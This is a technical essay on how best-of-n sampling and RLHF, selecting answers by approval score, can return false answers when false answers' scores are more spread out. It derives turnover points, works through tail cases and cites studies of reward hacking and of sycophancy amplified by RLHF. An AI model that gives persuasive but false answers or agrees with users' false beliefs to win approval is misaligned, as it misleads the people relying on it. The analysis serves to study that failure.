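# Selecting the most-approved answer when true answers are only slightly more persuasive on average

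## How a model comes to give the answer people approve of most

A language model writes its answer to a question one fragment of a word at a time, picking each fragment partly at random, so if a user asks the same question repeatedly, some of the answers may contradict others. Developers want users to get the better answers, but for many questions no automatic check can identify them, so developers rely on people's judgements in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and returns the one with the highest approval score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) retrains the model so that it gives well-approved answers more often.

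Picking the most-approved answer doesn't necessarily favour the truth, even if true answers are a little more persuasive than false ones on average. The average covers all the answers, but selection favours the most persuasive ones. If false answers vary more in how persuasive they are, or if there are many more of them, the most persuasive answer in a large batch can easily be false.

Hiring can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manager hires whoever interviews best, and competent applicants interview slightly better on average. Incompetent applicants vary more, because many freeze and a few are practised bluffers. The competent applicants' small advantage helps the manager choose well among four people, but among several thousand, the best interview will be an exceptionally good one, and those come from the bluffers.

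### From people's judgements to a score

An approval score is the number a procedure uses to rank an answer. It may be a person's rating, such as a mark from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or a prediction of what people would think. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers usually train on comparisons instead of marks. A rater sees two or more answers to the same question and picks the best. Some early projects let raters express the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then trained only on which answer they preferred.

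Raters judge answers relative to each other. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct. The rater may have found it clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative, and sometimes every answer offered is false.

Raters can't read everything a model will produce, so developers train a reward model as a stand-in for them. This is a second model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number, and its job is to predict which answer people will prefer. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers i and j have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers i is

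$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen, a lead of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 62% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible, so truth affects the fit only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

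Mathematics is an exception because developers can often check the final answer by machine. They can then label the correct solution as the preferred one, or skip the reward model and train directly on the result of the check. The problem of false answers winning approval is therefore most serious for questions that are hard to check this way.

### Two ways of selecting on the score

Best-of-n leaves the model as it is. For a question x, the procedure draws n independent answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, scores each one, and returns

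$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y),$$

the answer with the highest score. According to Lambert, techniques of this family are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each question. A close relative, rejection sampling, trains the model on the winning answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more for each question.

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities with which the model gives its answers. Left to maximise the score alone, the ideal result of training would be a model that always gave its top-scoring answer. In practice, training that goes too far can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a badly wrong answer. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement by KL divergence, which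 is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the trained one, training aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The form with $1/\beta$ comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which analyses why models trained on human preferences come to agree with users' false beliefs. There, β is called the tilt strength, and a larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger push towards high scores. In Lambert's book, β is the weight of the penalty itself, so a larger β has the opposite effect.

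Shapira and colleagues treat both n and β as controls on selection strength, meaning how strongly the procedure favours high scores. To isolate its effect, one has to hold the question and the starting model fixed, so that the pool of possible answers stays the same as n or β rises.

### What "more persuasive" can mean

The base rate p is the share of true answers in such a pool before any selection. The average edge δ is the mean approval score of the true answers minus that of the false ones. The spreads $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the true and false answers' scores. The pairwise win rate is the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one, and it depends on the edge and the spreads.

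The claim that true answers are more persuasive can mean that they score higher on average or that they win more than half of their pairwise comparisons with false answers, and either can be true without the other. Suppose nine in ten true answers score 0 and the tenth scores 10, while every false answer scores 0.5. The true answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, but lose nine comparisons out of ten.

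With normal (bell-shaped) scores this disagreement cannot arise. Take a question whose true answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0.5 and spread 1, and whose false answers have mean 0 and spread 1.2. The edge is δ = 0.5, half a standard deviation of the true scores. For normal scores, the pairwise win rate has a simple formula, which Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use in their analysis:

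$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1+1.44}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.32) \approx 0.63,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A true answer beats a false one about 63% of the time. Since the formula gives more than one half exactly when δ is positive, a higher mean and a win in most pairs come to the same thing here.

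Neither of them settles what happens in the upper tail, the highest-scoring part of the distribution. The share of answers that clear a given score shows the difference:

| Score | True answers above it | False answers above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.023% | 0.043% |

For any threshold below 3, a true answer is more likely than a false one to score above it. At 3 the chances are equal, because that score is exactly 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for each group, using that group's own standard deviation. At higher thresholds false answers are more likely to score above, and at 4 they are nearly twice as likely. Only about six answers in a thousand score above 3, so someone who draws ten will rarely see one.

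Both distributions in the example are light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare more slowly than exponentially, so a large pool contains a few scores far above the rest.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

The worry about selecting for approval comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. True answers have a small average edge in approval.
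2. False answers are more numerous than true ones, or more spread out in approval, or both.
3. The procedure returns an extreme scorer.

Conclusion: the returned answer is often false.

This argument shows how selection can go wrong but doesn't prove that it will, because the outcome depends on the sizes involved. The two conditions in premise 2 also have different effects. If false answers are more numerous but the spreads are equal, Yano and colleagues prove that with normal scores and a positive edge, the best-of-n answer becomes true almost surely as n grows, so enough selection overcomes the advantage false answers get from their number. If false answers have the larger spread, the returned answer becomes false almost surely. In that case, the share of returned answers that are true first rises with n and then falls, and the turnover point n* is a rough estimate of where the best false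 answer catches up with the best true one.

"Often false" also covers two different situations. If 20% of all answers in the example are true, about 26% of those scoring above 2 are true. Selection has then helped a little, though the chosen answer is still false about three times in four. In the second, worse situation, selection leaves the user worse off than a single random draw would. This happens only when selection is strong enough to reach scores that a false answer is more likely to exceed than a true one.

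Testing premise 1 requires scores for true and false answers to the same question, from either human judges or a reward model. Yano and colleagues took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model, drawn from mathematics and programming, and scored them with reward models from three families. True answers had the higher mean score across the settings they report. All of these questions had checkable answers. Only human ratings or persuasion experiments can measure how large the advantage of true answers is when people judge them.

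Premise 2 calls for data on both the base rate of correct answers and the spread of scores. The base rate comes from counting correct answers in a large sample, and it falls as questions get harder. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) briefly argues that this scarcity contributes to false acceptance, where the winning answer is unacceptable but passes as acceptable. Once a bad answer is winning, only adding a good answer can correct the mistake, because another bad one either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with a higher-scoring bad answer. The argument applies most strongly to hard questions, where good answers are rare, and while n is too small to bring in enough of them. Measuring spread requires the full set of scores. In Yano and colleagues' data, the false answers often had the larger variance, though one of the reward models was a notable exception.

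For best-of-n, premise 3 follows from arithmetic. The winner lies in the top 1% of the pool with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% for n = 10 and 47% for n = 64. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whether or Where?* that this matters in practice because developers usually grade reward models by measures that average over the whole range of answers, and a fault confined to the top percentile barely affects those measures. In one of their simulations, where larger n eventually lowered the true quality of the chosen answer, the reward model's ranking accuracy was still 0.828. That is far above the 63% in the running example, so a good pairwise win rate does not guarantee that a reward model ranks the top answers well.

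Premise 3 is less certain to hold for reinforcement learning. The trained model still gives a range of answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, by an amount that depends on β and on how close training comes to the ideal solution. With a strong penalty, the model may never reach the scores at which false answers predominate.

The conclusion can also be tested directly by raising the selection strength while keeping the question and the pool fixed, and counting how many of the returned answers are true. Gui and colleagues did this on public pools from several fields with checkable answers and found few cases in which more selection did harm, all in code generation. The pools held 32 answers per question. With half its answers true, the running example would also pass a test of that size, since at n = 32 it still returns a true answer more often than a false one.

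## Best-of-n as a contest between the best true answer and the best false one

Best-of-n returns a true answer exactly when the highest-scoring true answer in the batch outscores the highest-scoring false one. Yano and colleagues start from this fact and work out how high the best true and best false answers score as the batch grows.

In the running example, scores are normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and spread 1 for true answers and mean 0 and spread 1.2 for false ones. The base rate p starts at 0.5. The author calculated all percentages for this example, and all other figures without a named source, from the formulas, sometimes using numerical integration.

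### How high each side reaches

A batch of n answers holds about np true ones and n(1 − p) false ones, but the exact count varies. Yano and colleagues prove that this variation stops mattering in large batches, as long as a few more or fewer true answers barely change the chance of a correct pick. It does matter in small batches. At p = 0.1, for example, about 35% of batches of ten contain no true answer.

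Next comes the top score. Take m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. The best of them lands near the score that only one draw in m exceeds. The chance of landing more than z spreads above the mean shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$, and setting this equal to 1/m gives $z \approx \sqrt{2\log m}$, where log is the natural logarithm. So the best of m draws sits at about

$$M(m) \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}.$$

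The mean enters once, as a fixed head start. The spread multiplies a term that keeps growing, though very slowly: the square root is about 3.0 for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000. In the example,

$$\text{best true} \approx 0.5 + \sqrt{2\log(np)}, \qquad \text{best false} \approx 1.2\sqrt{2\log(n(1-p))}.$$

The true side starts 0.5 ahead. The false side gains 0.2 on it each time the square root grows by 1. To find where the lead runs out, Yano and colleagues drop p, which matters less and less as n grows, and set the two expressions equal:

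$$\delta = (\sigma_F - \sigma_T)\sqrt{2\log n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)^2}\right).$$

In the running example, n* = exp(0.25/0.08) = exp(3.125), or about 23. If σ_F is 1.1 instead of 1.2, n* becomes exp(0.25/0.02) = exp(12.5), or about 270,000. Halving the difference between the spreads quadruples the exponent, which raises n* to the fourth power. A developer who measured the two spreads with an error of 0.05 could be wrong about n* by several orders of magnitude.

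The two maxima also fluctuate from batch to batch, so a gap between their typical values predicts the winner reliably only if it is large compared with the fluctuations. Yano and colleagues' limit theorem gives the chance of a true winner in terms of this gap, measured in units of the fluctuation. The chance tends to 1 if the gap grows without bound in favour of the true answers, to 0 if it grows without bound in favour of the false ones, and to something in between if it approaches a finite value. The theorem covers far more than normal scores because its proof rests on the classical result that the rescaled maximum of a very large sample can follow only three families of distribution, if it settles into any distribution at all.

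If scores are normally distributed, then as n goes to infinity, the top-scoring answer almost certainly comes from whichever group, true or false, has the larger spread. In that limit, the higher mean decides the outcome only when the spreads are equal. The base rate of true answers doesn't affect the limit, but it strongly affects the outcome at finite n.

### Why two draws and ten thousand draws reward different things

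With n = 2, there is no need for any theory of extremes. Both answers are true with probability p², and then the winner is certainly true. One is true and the other false with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the true one wins at the pairwise win rate W. Adding these up and subtracting p gives the gain from the second draw:

$$S_2 - S_1 = p(1-p)(2W - 1),$$

where $S_n$ is the chance that best-of-n returns a true answer, so $S_1 = p$. The gain is positive exactly when W exceeds one half, whatever the base rate. In the running example W is 62.6%, so truth's share rises from 50% to 56.3%.

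If σ_F is 1.1 instead, the win rate becomes 63.2% and truth's share at n = 2 becomes 56.6%. An evaluator comparing answers in pairs would need a very large sample to tell the two cases apart, yet their turnover points differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Pairwise comparisons are mostly between middling answers, where the difference in means matters most. In a large batch, only the extreme answers matter, and which side produces them depends mainly on the spreads.

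Yano and colleagues combine the first step and the limit into four patterns:

| Pairwise win rate of true answers | Side that wins in the limit | Truth's share as n grows | Normal scores that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one half | True | Rises throughout | δ > 0 and σ_T ≥ σ_F |
| Above one half | False | Rises, then falls | δ > 0 and σ_F > σ_T |
| Below one half | True | Falls, then recovers | δ < 0 and σ_T > σ_F |
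| Below one half | False | Falls throughout | δ < 0 and σ_F ≥ σ_T |

The running example follows the second pattern, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. In the third pattern, a test at small n would lead a developer to abandon a selection procedure that works well at large n. Swapping the labels in the running example produces this pattern. True answers now have mean 0 and spread 1.2, and false ones have mean 0.5 and spread 1. Truth's share drops to 44% at n = 2 and 40% at n = 8, and it passes 50% again only after a couple of hundred draws.

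With normal scores, the first step and the limit rule out extra changes of direction in between, though they don't for score distributions in general. Gui and colleagues prove that truth's share under best-of-n can't change direction more often than the share of true answers does as one moves up the ranking. With normal scores, the share of true answers changes direction at most once.

### The exact curve, and how rough n* is

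The same paper gives an exact expression for best-of-n, which Gui and colleagues credit to earlier work. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, so that u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and write Q(u) for the share of true answers at rank u. Then

$$S_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The weight $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. As n grows, it concentrates near u = 1, so the result for a batch of n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking. Selection changes which part of the curve Q determines the result, but not Q itself.

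Bayes' rule supplies the curve itself. At a given score s,

$$\text{odds of truth at } s = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{f_T(s)}{f_F(s)},$$

where $f_T$ and $f_F$ are the densities of the true and false answers' scores. In the running example, the density ratio climbs to 1.59 at a score of 1.64 and then declines. It is back to 1 at 3.38 and down to 0.68 at a score of 4. With p = 0.5, an answer scoring 1.64 is therefore true about 61% of the time, and no batch size can do better than that.

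Integrating over the winner's score gives the whole curve for p = 0.5:

| n | Chance that the returned answer is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 16 | 59% |
| 32 | 57% |
| 64 | 55% |
| 128 | 53% |
| 256 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 31% |

The peak comes at about n = 8, before n* ≈ 23, and selection doesn't become worse than a random draw until about n = 240. Yano and colleagues don't present n* as the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the best n they observed in their simulations with normal scores. The mismatch is much larger for σ_F = 1.1, where the share of selected answers that are true peaks at about 66% after roughly a hundred draws and is still about 57% at n* ≈ 270,000.

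Two approximations make n* too small as an estimate of where the best false answer catches up. The first is dropping p, which ignores that each side gets only half the draws. With p restored, the two expressions cross at n = 46. The second is the square-root formula, which overstates how fast a maximum grows. The two sides draw level when the best of each is 2.5 spreads above its own mean, since 0.5 + 2.5 = 1.2 × 2.5. Under the formula, 23 normal draws are enough to reach that height, but the average maximum gets there only with about 100 draws on each side, or a batch of about 200. The approximation is known to converge slowly, and Yano and colleagues found that it was still off by 3–4% on average at n = 32.

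The share of true answers changes gradually around both the peak and the crossing. It is nearly the same anywhere from 4 to 16 draws, and falls to 43% only at a thousand draws. Readers who apply "the answer becomes false almost surely" to best-of-64 will greatly overestimate the harm from a gap in spread of this size.

The base rate matters far more. If p falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the formula for n* still gives 23, since it doesn't include p. But when p is included in the two expressions, the best true answer trails the best false one at every batch size, by at least about 0.9. In the exact calculation, the odds of a true answer start at 1 to 9 and selection can multiply them by at most 1.59, so the probability of selecting a true answer can never pass 15%. It peaks at about 14%, near n = 8, compared with 10% for a single random draw. In this example, whenever the base rate is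 below about 38%, no batch size makes best-of-n return a true answer more often than a false one.

### What numbers do and what spread does

Bayes' rule separates two advantages that false answers can have. If they are more numerous, the starting odds p/(1 − p) are lower, which lowers the odds that an answer is true by the same factor at every score. If their scores are more spread out, the density ratio behaves differently as scores rise, and only this advantage can turn selection against true answers.

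A lack of numbers can still do a lot of damage. Suppose one true answer faces ten false ones, all with the same spread σ, and the true one has an edge of half a spread. It beats any particular false answer 64% of the time. It beats all ten only about 18.5% of the time. With no edge at all, the figure would be one in eleven, or 9%, so the edge doubles the truth's chances and still leaves a false winner four times out of five. (Multiplying 0.64 by itself ten times would give 1%, which is far too low, because the ten contests share the same true answer. If it happens to be a very persuasive one, it tends to win them all.)

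More draws don't make this problem worse, since they bring in more true answers too. With p = 0.1, both spreads equal to 1 and δ = 0.5, the chance that the selected answer is true rises from 10% with a single draw to 18% at n = 10, 27% at n = 100, 34% at n = 1,000 and 42% at n = 10,000. It reaches one half only after roughly 200,000 draws. The chance approaches 100% as n grows, as the theorem requires, but no chat product will draw anywhere near enough answers to get there. A perfect checker would need only 44 draws to return a true answer 99% of the time, because it needs just one to be present.

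Gui and colleagues show why the winner's chance of being true rises so slowly with n. If the scores of true and false answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the chance of a false winner shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds that an answer is true by a constant factor, but raising the top score by another unit requires multiplying n by a larger factor each time.

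All of this assumes normal distributions. Other distributions with equal spreads and the same average edge for true answers lead to different eventual outcomes, depending on how quickly the upper tail thins out.

Suppose the scores of true and false answers both have exponential upper tails with scale b, so that the chance of exceeding a high score s falls in proportion to $e^{-s/b}$. Shifting the true answers' tail upward by δ multiplies its height by $e^{\delta/b}$ at every high score, so selection improves the odds of truth by at most that factor. If δ = 0.5 and b = 1, the factor is 1.65, which raises a base rate of 50% to 62% and a base rate of 10% to about 15%. Gui and colleagues show that the chance of selecting a true answer reaches this plateau quickly, after which more draws don't help. Yano and colleagues' theorem gives the same limiting probability, since with exponential tails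 the highest true and false scores grow at the same rate and the gap between them stays finite.

With heavy, power-law tails, selection helps at first, but as the batch grows, the chance that the selected answer is true falls back to the base rate. If density falls in proportion to $s^{-4}$, a true answer with an edge of 0.5 is 1.23 times as likely as a false one to score exactly 10, but only 1.02 times as likely to score 100, because half a point matters little among scores that large. When scores are normally distributed and false answers have the larger spread, the chance falls below the base rate. In one calculation by Gui and colleagues, half the answers were true, the edge was 1 and errors followed Student's t-distribution (a bell curve with power-law tails). The best batch size was 5, 11 or between 22 and 24, depending on how heavy the tails were. Changing the size of the errors hardly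 affected these numbers.

| Upper tails (equal spreads, δ = 0.5) | Most that selection can multiply the odds by in the limit | Truth's eventual share from p = 0.1 | From p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No maximum | 100%, very slowly | 100%, slowly |
| Exponential, b = 1 | 1.65 | 15% | 62% |
| Power law | 1 | 10% | 50% |

Gui and colleagues find that when the two groups differ in more than their means, the group with the heavier kind of tail wins at very high scores. If both have the same kind, the one with the larger scale wins, and the mean decides only if the scales match too. In the running example, the logarithm of the density ratio is $-0.153s^2 + 0.5s + 0.057$. The edge contributes the term in s and the difference in spread contributes the term in s², so the difference in spread outweighs the edge at high enough scores.

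Real ratings often have a top mark, which puts another limit on accuracy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses the simplest case, where the scorer only marks each answer as right or wrong and best-of-n picks among those marked right. As n grows, the batch becomes almost certain to contain at least one approved answer, and accuracy then equals the scorer's precision, the share of approved answers that are true. Suppose a scorer approves 60% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Precision is 60% when p = 0.5 and 14% when p = 0.1. The same applies to marks from 1 to 5. Once a batch reliably contains an answer with a 5, accuracy depends only on the share of 5s that go to true answers, and drawing more answers cannot improve it.

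### Are the draws independent?

Yano and colleagues assume that the answers in a batch are independent draws from the same distribution. For plain best-of-n on one question, this is close to true because the model generates each answer afresh with the same settings. The assumption fails if the procedure shows the model its earlier attempts or steers it towards answers unlike those it has already given.

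A model might average 50% accuracy because it has even odds on each question, or because it always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. The running example describes the first model. For the second, selection does not change accuracy at any n. Most real sets of questions lie somewhere between, so putting an average p into the formulas will usually overstate the effect of selection. Gui and colleagues add that an average over questions can have several peaks as n grows even if each question has only one, for instance when easy questions peak at small n and hard ones at large n.

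The theory also treats scores as continuous, with no highest possible value. But a model with a limited answer length has a finite set of possible answers, and on a short factual question it may give only a handful of them often. With enough draws, best-of-n will find the highest-scoring answer the model can give, so the final result for each question depends on whether that answer is true. Averages and spreads still describe how the selected score rises before then.

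### Are the scores normal, and is the extra spread at the top?

Reward-model scores are only roughly normally distributed. Yano and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For one reward model, a normal curve passed the test for only 9% of the sets of false-answer scores, while a skewed version passed for 41%.

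Skew matters here because the standard deviation measures spread in both directions, while best-of-n depends mainly on the upper tail. Suppose nine in ten false answers have normal scores with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. The rest are garbled or break off halfway, and their scores centre on −2.7. Together, the false answers have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1.35, so the edge is the same 0.5 as in the running example and the false answers are even more spread out. The formula for n* would predict that selection turns harmful at about the third draw, but the share of selected answers that are true keeps rising however large n becomes. Nearly all the extra spread comes from the garbled or unfinished answers, which are almost never selected when n is large. Among high-scoring answers, the false ones are fewer and slightly less persuasive than the true ones. Only 0.31% of false answers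 score above 3, against 0.62% of true answers.

The reverse can happen too, since a few very persuasive false answers would barely change the standard deviation but could win every large batch. Yano and colleagues' measurements hint at both cases. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions (school-level word problems), false answers had the larger variance under all six reward models, but their scores also leaned towards the low side under all six, so some of that variance is harmless. On MATH with Pythia-12B, one reward model gave true answers the larger variance, but the false answers' scores leaned further towards the high side.

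The result depends on whether the highest-scoring true answer beats the highest-scoring false one. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, how quickly false answers become rarer as scores rise, which shows whether the tail is normal, exponential or heavy.

Even a careful plot can miss rare errors, because a sample is unlikely to contain events much rarer than one in its own size. Gui and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors, however rare, eventually bring the share of selected answers that are true back down to the base rate as n grows, even if the other scores are well behaved. Suppose a reward model badly misjudges one answer in 10,000. In batches of 32, these errors can change that share by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which few experiments could detect. But about 63% of batches of 10,000 would contain at least one. A curve that is still rising at n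 = 32 is therefore good evidence about batches of up to 32, but little evidence about batches of 10,000.

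## What the KL penalty does to the share of true answers

Reinforcement learning maximises the average approval score minus the KL penalty, whose weight is 1/β. If training does this perfectly, the trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big].$$

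To see why nothing does better, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the objective, for any trained model π, as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Training can't change the left-hand term, and KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals $\pi_\beta$.

If one answer scores a point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 4. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z, but doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

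### Which group gains

Write $m_T(\beta)$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's true answers, and $m_F(\beta)$ for the same average among its false ones. Reweighting multiplies each group's total probability by its average, so

$$\text{odds of truth after training} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_T(\beta)}{m_F(\beta)}.$$

The share of false answers rises exactly when $m_F$ is larger than $m_T$. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any yes-or-no property of an answer, so it holds for falsehood as well as for agreement with the user. They also show that the false share changes by $p(1-p)(m_F - m_T)/Z$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model's answers are nearly always true or nearly always false, so training moves the share most on questions where the model often gives both.

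With a strong penalty, β is small and $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + βr. The difference between the two averages is then about βδ, and the share of true answers rises by about p(1 − p)βδ. The average edge δ affects this approximation, but the spreads, the tails and the pairwise win rate do not. So if true answers have any positive edge, training helps when the penalty is strong enough, though perhaps not by much. In the running example (true answers with mean 0.5 and spread 1, false ones with mean 0 and spread 1.2, half of all answers true), β = 0.1 raises the share of true answers from 50% to 51.2%.

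Best-of-2 depends on the pairwise win rate instead, so the two methods can change the share of true answers in opposite directions. In the earlier pool, nine in ten true answers score 0, the tenth scores 10 and every false answer scores 0.5. Best-of-2 cuts the share of true answers from 50% to 30%, because a true answer usually loses to a false one. Training at β = 0.1 raises the share from 50% to 52.7%, because true answers have the higher mean score.

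This matters for how one reads human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, the edge in mean score equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer a true answer to a false one. A few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins in that average. Suppose 90% of true answers each beat a false one 62% of the time, and the other 10% are so badly written that they win once in a thousand. True answers still win about 56% of all comparisons, but their edge is about −0.25, so training under a very strong penalty lowers their share. (The loss is tiny and reverses once β passes about 0.13, since the badly written answers soon have almost no probability left to lose.)

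At larger β the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few high-scoring answers can be enough to increase a group's share. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which undesirable answers always score 1, while the others score a large number R with probability η and 0 otherwise. As β grows, selection first increases the undesirable behaviour and then reduces it. Swapping the labels makes the share of true answers rise and then fall. For example, if every true answer scores 1, while 1% of false answers score 5 and the rest score 0, true answers score 0.95 higher on average and win 99% of their comparisons with false ones. From a base rate of 50%, their share rises to about 61% near β = 0.65, returns to 50% by β = 1.04, and falls to 3% at β = 2.

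### The normal case

For normal scores with mean μ and spread σ, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is $e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}$. Putting this into the odds formula and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{change in the log-odds of truth} = \beta\delta - \frac{\beta^2(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2)}{2}.$$

True answers' average advantage in persuasiveness, $\delta$, changes the log-odds of a true answer in proportion to $\beta$, while the difference in variance changes them in proportion to $\beta^2$. If false answers vary more in persuasiveness, the variance effect therefore outweighs the average advantage once $\beta$ is large enough. The share of true answers peaks at $\beta = \delta/(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2)$ and returns to its value at $\beta = 0$ when $\beta$ is twice that large.

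In the running example, the formula becomes 0.5β − 0.22β². Starting from p = 0.5, the share of true answers peaks at about 57% near β = 1.14, returns to 50% near β = 2.27, and falls to about 18% at β = 4.

Shapira and colleagues prove that at each value of β, a further small increase raises any property that is positively correlated with score among the answers the model gives at that β. The share of true answers therefore keeps rising only as long as the trained model's true answers outscore its false ones on average. Reweighting a normal distribution moves its mean to μ + βσ² without changing its spread, so the true answers' mean is 0.5 + β and the false answers' mean is 1.44β. The false answers' mean starts lower but rises faster, and the share of true answers peaks at β = 1.14, when both means are 1.64. That is also the score at which a single answer is most likely to be true.

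The base rate of true answers affects the result only by setting the starting odds. In this example, training multiplies the odds that an answer is true by at most 1.33, which happens at β = 1.14. Multiplying by 1.33 raises a base rate of 10% to about 13%, and true answers become a majority only if the base rate is above about 43%.

If the spreads are equal, the β² term vanishes and the log-odds of a true answer rise by βδ, which grows without limit as β increases. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the share of true answers passes one half at β ≈ 4.4. Best-of-n needed roughly 200,000 draws to reach the same share.

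The turning points in β are much less sensitive to measurement error than the turnover point n*. If the false answers' spread is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the peak moves from β = 1.14 to about 2.4, and the share of true answers at the peak rises from 57% to about 64%. The same change raises n* from 23 to about 270,000. A developer who is slightly wrong about the spreads will misjudge the best β badly, but only by a factor of about two.

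The KL penalty determines how far selection goes, but whether selection at a given β favours true answers depends on the scores. In the running example, strengthening the penalty from β = 4 to β = 1.14 makes training raise the share of true answers instead of lowering it, but only because selection stops sooner. If false answers have both the higher mean score and the larger spread, training lowers that share at every β above zero, and a stronger penalty only makes the drop smaller.

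Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related result for training on automatic checks that sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same starting model and the same verdicts from the checker, but some accepted answers that are correct in one world are wrong in the other, and vice versa. Training runs identically in both, because neither the reward nor the penalty depends on correctness. A correction that reduces wrong answers in one world will therefore reduce correct answers in the other. KL divergence limits only the size of the change in the share of true answers, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ in either direction. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points, and one above 2 sets no limit.

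### Best-of-n on the same scale

Best-of-n has no penalty, but the distribution of its winners also has a KL divergence from the starting model, so one can ask how far a given n moves the answers. The winner's rank u has density $nu^{n-1}$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by that amount. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since the average of log u among winners is −1/n,

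$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The result is 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 10 and 3.2 nats for n = 64.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have used it as if it were exact. It is close when every possible answer is so improbable that a batch rarely contains the same one twice, as with long answers. When a few answers hold most of the probability, the true divergence can be far lower. With two equally likely answers, for example, it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at around 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?".

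The formula is exact for the running example because its scores are continuous. The next table pairs each batch size with the β that moves the model equally far from its starting point.

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | True answers returned | β with the same KL | True answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | n = 2 | 56% | 0.56 | 55% |
| 1.20 | n = 8 | 60% | 1.42 | 57% |
| 3.17 | n = 64 | 55% | 2.28 | 50% |
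| 5.93 | n = 1,024 | 43% | 3.04 | 37% |
| 8.21 | n = 10,000 | 31% | 3.51 | 28% |

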